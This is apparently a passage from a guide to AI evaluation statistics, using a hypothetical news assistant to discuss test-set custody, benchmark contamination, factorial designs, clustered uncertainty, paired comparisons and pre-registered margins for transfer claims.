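| Who wrote the items? | Two freelancers, 2–27 March 2026; neither worked on the training pairs or sold similar items elsewhere |
| Who held them? | An outside auditor, from 30 March |
| What identifies the file? | A hash that the auditor published on 30 March |
| Who saw them? | The writers, two annotators and the auditor; the company hosting the assistant saw the questions on 12 May, but not the labels |
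| Who ran the test? | The auditor, once, on 12 May, with a named version of the assistant, its prompt, its harness and a frozen archive |
| What did the makers learn? | The overall score on 13 May; the individual errors on 1 June |
| What is the set's status? | Development only since 1 June |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the string. Publishing the test file's hash before the first run lets the auditor prove later that nobody replaced the difficult items, without revealing them in advance. The hash doesn't prove that nobody read the items, so the record should also list failed and abandoned runs, since each may have revealed questions or scores.

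ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, groups its tasks by how exposed they are. Public tasks are for development. It tests commercial models on semi-private tasks, which pass through the computers of the companies that host the models, so their protection depends partly on those companies not keeping or using them. It reserves fully private tasks for competitions in which entries run without internet access. Even the private tasks of the first ARC-AGI benchmark lost some protection, because several competitions used the same 100 tasks and reported many scores on them.

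The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath has a different weakness. Epoch AI, the research organization that runs it, keeps most of the problems from the public. But OpenAI, whose models Epoch AI tests, funded the benchmark and received the problems and most of the solutions. Epoch AI says OpenAI agreed not to train on them, and later acknowledged that it should have disclosed the arrangement sooner.

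Epoch AI withheld the solutions to a subset of FrontierMath problems, so it can check whether OpenAI's models do worse on that subset than on the rest. On 50 problems, a score of 25% has a standard error of about 6 points, so this check would detect only a large advantage. A commercial developer may see the questions in ARC Prize's semi-private tasks during a test, whereas OpenAI had most of FrontierMath's answers beforehand. A custody record should therefore list access to questions and answers separately for each developer whose models are tested.

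## Combining the shifts and computing the uncertainty

Each of the makers' four claims covers a change in one condition, but users may meet several changes at once. A newsroom might run the assistant on a new publisher's interviews from 2026, with its own search tool. Suppose the makers test this combination and the score falls from 84% to 55%. That is a serious failure, but any of the four changes could be the cause. Changing one condition at a time would show which changes lower the score by themselves, but not what happens when two occur together.

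### An interaction between source and tool

Suppose the makers test new sources and a new search tool both separately and together.

| | Familiar tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 publishers | 84% | 76% |
| Eight held-out publishers | 71% | 52% |

New sources alone cost 13 points and the new tool alone costs 8. If the losses added up, the assistant would score 63% with both changes. It scores 52%, so there is an interaction of −11 points:

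interaction = both changes − new sources only − new tool only + neither = 52 − 71 − 76 + 84 = −11.

One possible reason is that the new tool returns only the first 200 words of an article unless the assistant requests more. The 12 publishers usually put the main fact in those words, so the assistant rarely needs to request more. If the eight other publishers often put it further down, the assistant misses it only when both the publishers and the tool change.

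Interactions also occur in real agents. In one experiment, *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) removed the planning feature from an agent's harness. On hospital web tasks, success fell by 18 points with GPT-OSS-120B but didn't change with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Testing only the Qwen model would have suggested that planning doesn't matter for these tasks.

In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared 26 image classification methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets. Combined shifts usually hurt performance more than single ones, but adding easier shifts to a very hard one made little further difference.

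A score floor can produce the same pattern. If the assistant scored 60% with new sources and 55% with a new tool, adding the losses would predict 31% with both. But guessing would still score about 50%, so the makers would probably find a positive interaction of about 19 points that would not reflect the assistant's skill. In the main example, the floor keeps the interaction from falling below −13 points, so −11 may understate the problem. A ceiling can also hide differences if the items are so easy that scores are near 100% in every condition.

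The makers can check whether an interaction depends on the scale used to measure losses. In this example, adding the losses in log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), predicts a score of 60% with both changes. Multiplying the fractions of the above-chance score that remain after each change predicts 66%. Both predictions are well above the observed 52%, so the interaction doesn't depend on measuring losses in points.

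### Sixteen cells or eight

Four conditions with two settings each give 16 combinations, or cells. In the table, S stands for new sources, P for a later period, D for unfamiliar discourse and T for a changed tool.

| | News, familiar tool | News, new tool | Interviews, familiar tool | Interviews, new tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources and period | **none** | T | D | **DT** |
| New sources | S | **ST** | **SD** | SDT |
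| Later period | P | **PT** | **PD** | PDT |
| New sources, later period | **SP** | SPT | SPD | **SPDT** |

Testing all 16 cells lets the makers estimate every effect and interaction. If they can't test them all, they can test the eight cells in bold, which have an even number of changes. Each condition is new in four of these cells and familiar in the other four. The effect of new sources is the average score in SP, SD, ST and SPDT minus the average in the other four.

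The half design can't separate some of the interactions. To estimate the source–tool interaction, the makers would compare the cells where both are new or both familiar (none, PD, ST and SPDT) with the cells where only one is new. But the same comparison also estimates the period–discourse interaction, so the result is the sum of the two. A result of −11 could mean −11 and 0, or −20 and +9. As NIST explains in its statistics handbook, the six two-way interactions in such a design form three inseparable pairs. Here the pairs are source–tool with period–discourse, source–period with discourse–tool, and source–discourse with period–tool. The design also mixes each condition's own effect with the interaction of the other three.

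Statisticians usually justify a half design by assuming that the interactions it mixes in are negligible. The 2×2 example shows why that assumption is risky for transfer tests. The half design also leaves out all four cells with a single change, the ones that correspond to the makers' claims.

Halving the number of cells mainly saves the work of setting up eight more conditions. It doesn't necessarily make the estimates more precise, even though each cell gets twice as many items when the total stays the same. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026) cites a proof that the full and half designs are equally precise when each effect is the same for every item.

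If the makers later want to isolate the tool's interactions, they can add four cells instead of the remaining eight. NIST's method is to repeat with the new tool the four cells already tested with the familiar one, which adds T, SPT, SDT and PDT. The 12 cells then separate all the two-way interactions, if interactions among three or more conditions are negligible. With five conditions, a half design is less ambiguous from the start. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested five changes to small language models in 16 of 32 possible combinations, which was enough to separate every two-way interaction from the others.

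### What counts as one observation

The assistant scored 71% on 800 items from eight publishers. If the items were independent, the standard error of 1.6 points would give a 95% interval of 71% ± 3.1. Suppose its accuracy on the eight publishers, with 100 items each, was 58%, 61%, 66%, 70%, 73%, 77%, 80% and 83%. These figures have a standard deviation of about 9 points. With the publisher as the unit, there are eight observations, and the interval is

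71 ± 2.36 × 9 ÷ √8 = 71 ± 7.5.

The factor 2.36 replaces the usual 1.96 because eight observations give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. It comes from the t distribution with 8 − 1 = 7 degrees of freedom.

Both intervals are correct. The ±3.1 applies to the assistant's performance on more items from these eight publishers, while the ±7.5 applies to its average performance across the kind of publishers from which the makers drew the eight. The first claim is about new publishers in general, so it needs the wider interval. That interval assumes a random draw, so the makers can't rely on it if they chose the eight because their archives were easy to obtain.

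The design effect shows how much the grouping matters. It is the factor by which grouping raises the variance of the score:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between two items from the same group. In the example, ρ is only about 0.03, but with 100 items per publisher the design effect is about 3.9. The 800 items are therefore worth about 200 independent ones.

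The effect of grouping on uncertainty varies widely across real benchmarks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the tendency of items from the same group to be right or wrong together. For Anthropic models, the clustered error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, where many questions share a passage, but only 1.1 times on RACE-H, another reading test. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27% but did not change the ranking of models.

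The correction becomes unreliable with few groups. For the eight publishers, Miller's formula with the usual factor of 1.96 gives ±5.8, which is too narrow. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 groups as a common minimum for such methods. The t interval is safer with eight, although it assumes that publishers' accuracies roughly follow a bell curve.

The same reasoning applies to periods and tools. One new search tool is a single observation about new tools, even if the makers test it on 10,000 items. They can measure the loss with that tool precisely, but not how much the loss would vary between tools. Three later half-years are three observations, and not a random sample of the future. If the makers rewrite each article in three forms, the three versions also form one group. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) similarly groups 600 agent requests by the 60 original requests they came from.

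### More items or more publishers

With 100 items per publisher, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.5 points between publishers. The observed standard deviation is 9 points, and subtracting the chance variance leaves a standard deviation of about 7.8 points for real differences. Adding more items per publisher reduces only the chance variation. The table gives the interval the makers could expect from different designs if these estimates are right.

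| Publishers | Items from each | Total items | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 800 | ±7.5 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | ±7.0 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | ±6.6 |
| 16 | 50 | 800 | ±5.4 |
| 16 | 100 | 1,600 | ±4.8 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | ±4.1 |

Spreading 800 items over 40 publishers is more informative than collecting 8,000 from eight. It also costs more in licences and setup, and it leaves only 20 items per publisher, which is too few to judge any one of them.

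*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school arithmetic problems from templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between random draws. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Intervals meant to contain the model's score on the full collection 95% of the time did so only 51% of the time when they treated the 100 problems as independent. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%.

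The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where ρ for tasks from the same repository was typically about 0.03. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Results from ten earlier systems were enough to predict the increase for a typical new system to within 3%. The makers could similarly use their leave-one-publisher-out scores to plan how many publishers they need. Qiu also found that the formula must account for small collections. If only ten publishers matter to the makers' users and the test includes eight of them, little uncertainty about publishers remains.

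### Paired comparisons and repeated runs

When two systems answer the same items, the makers should compute the difference on each item and then average the differences. Some items are hard for both systems, and subtracting the scores cancels out this shared difficulty. If the items are independent, the standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of items.

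The makers treat each publisher as one unit and compute the difference in accuracy between the assistant and the base model for each. On the eight held-out publishers, the assistant leads by 13 points on average. If the differences have a standard deviation of 5 points, the interval is 13 ± 4.2. If the makers ignored the pairing and the base model's accuracy also varied by 9 points between publishers, the interval would be about ±9.7.

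Pairing also helps when the makers change only the tool, because they can run the same items with both tools. Suppose the drop in score from switching to the new tool has a standard deviation of 3 points across the 12 familiar publishers and 6 across the eight new ones. The interaction is the difference between the average drops, 8 points for familiar publishers and 19 for new ones, and its interval is −11 ± 5.2. This is narrower than the interval for the 71% score, even though the interaction combines four scores, because pairing cancels out each publisher's general difficulty. Pairing can't do this for a drop from familiar to new publishers, since the two sets contain different articles.

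Language models can give different answers to the same item, so evaluators often run each item several times. Miller shows that if the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items, a second run cuts the variance by a third, and more runs can cut it by at most two thirds in total. The makers should average the runs for each item before computing the uncertainty, because repeated answers to one item don't count as separate items. Under the same assumption, unlimited runs would at best narrow the interval for the eight publishers from ±7.5 to about ±6.9.

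Distinguishing the effect of a changed condition from chance still requires repeated runs. Wang and colleagues ran five models in five harnesses three times on 107 medical tasks. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. On tasks with long clinical workflows, where success was rare, differences between runs accounted for 40%. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) attribute up to half of a model's variance to harmless changes in the prompt. They call this an upper bound because they ran each prompt once and couldn't separate the effect of wording from random variation.

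### Ratios and worst scores

The gain retained on the held-out publishers was 13 ÷ 22, or 59%. Both numbers are uncertain. Suppose the eight gains behind the 13 have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the 12 gains behind the 22 have one of 4. To find the interval, the makers can test each possible value r by asking whether

(gain on new publishers) − r × (gain on familiar publishers)

differs significantly from zero. The values that pass this test, known as Fieller's method, run from about 40% to 80%. The makers therefore can't say whether most of the gain carried over. If the gain on familiar publishers were itself not clearly different from zero, the ratio would have no useful interval, and they should report the two gains separately.

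The assistant can also do badly on one publisher without the average showing it. The lowest of the eight scores is 58%, but the lowest of several scores tends to be too low, just as the best score among 20 checkpoints tends to be too high. If the assistant's true accuracy were 71% on every publisher, the lowest of eight scores would still average about 65%. Allowing for chance, the best estimate of its accuracy on the lowest-scoring publisher is about 61%. The makers can check this with new items from that publisher. The assistant could still do worse on a publisher outside the eight.

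### No significant drop and a small drop

A drop is statistically significant if its interval excludes zero. A drop that isn't significant isn't necessarily small. Suppose a test on a few publishers finds a drop of 4 points with an interval from −5 to 13. The drop isn't significant, but the data are compatible with a drop of 13 points. A larger test might find a drop of 2 points with an interval from 0.5 to 3.5, which is significant but too small to matter to most users.

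To show that a loss is small, the makers have to set a margin in advance, the largest drop they would accept, and then show that the whole interval for the loss lies below it. The margin should depend on how the assistant is used. If users say it saves them time as long as it is right at least 74% of the time, and its familiar score is 84%, the margin is 10 points.

This rule makes small tests hard to pass, which removes the incentive to run them. With eight new publishers, the interval for the drop is about ±7.7 points, since the familiar score is uncertain too, so the observed drop would have to be below 2.3 points to pass. If the true drop were 5 points, the assistant would pass only about one time in five. With 40 publishers and 20 items from each, it would pass about half the time.

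### A plan and its results

Suppose the makers had fixed the following plan before scoring any item.

| Question | Decision |
|---|---|
| What do we test? | One frozen version of the assistant, with its prompt and harness |
| Which conditions? | Familiar; new sources; latest half-year; interviews; new tool; new sources with the new tool |
| How many items? | Familiar: 2,400 from 12 publishers. New sources: 800 from eight. Latest half-year: 2,000 from the 12. Interviews: 1,200 from the 12. The tool conditions reuse the familiar and new-source items |
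| What is the unit? | The publisher, with one run per item and two more runs on 200 random items |
| What do we measure? | The drop from the familiar score, with a 95% t interval |
| What is the margin? | 10 points |
| When does a condition pass? | Pass if the whole interval is below 10; fail if it is all above 10; otherwise undecided |
| When do we claim general transfer? | Only if all five changed conditions pass |
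| What about the worst publisher? | If one scores below 60%, test 200 new items from it; a second score below 60% rules out the general claim |
| What is exploratory? | The interaction and the gain retained |
| What if the plan changes? | Record each change and its reason, and add no items after seeing scores |

The margin here applies to the source drop because users care about the accuracy they get, whatever causes it to fall. A claim that competence was lost would also require the target drop.

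| Condition | Score | Drop in points | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 84% | – | – | baseline |
| New sources | 71% | 13 | 5.3 to 20.7 | undecided |
| Latest half-year | 76% | 8 | 5.1 to 10.9 | undecided |
| Interviews | 70% | 14 | 10.5 to 17.5 | fail |
| New tool | 76% | 8 | 6.1 to 9.9 | pass |
| New sources and new tool | 52% | 32 | 23.5 to 40.5 | fail |

The publisher that scored 58% scores 62% on 200 new items, so its result doesn't rule out the general claim. The two failed conditions do rule it out. The new tool and the latest half-year show the same drop, but only the new tool passes, because the makers could run the same items with both tools. The new tool's drop is statistically significant but within the margin.

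If the test on new sources does not pass, the makers may not keep adding publishers and rechecking until it does, since repeated checking would eventually produce a pass by luck. They can plan a second test with more publishers and report both results.

The makers would need no statistical correction if they required all five conditions to pass, but they would need one to advertise the single pass by itself, because any of the five could have passed by chance. A simple correction uses 99% intervals instead of 95%. The new tool's interval then runs from 5.3 to 10.7, and its result becomes undecided. *MisleadQA* (2026) uses this kind of correction for its two main comparisons and labels all its other intervals exploratory.

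Plans also change for practical reasons, and readers need to know how. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) planned to test 242 configurations of a search system but completed 167. It lists the planned and completed parts side by side and explains that one component was left out because each setup took about 14 hours. If one of the eight publishers withdrew its articles, the makers should report the loss in the same way and widen the interval to reflect the seven that remain.
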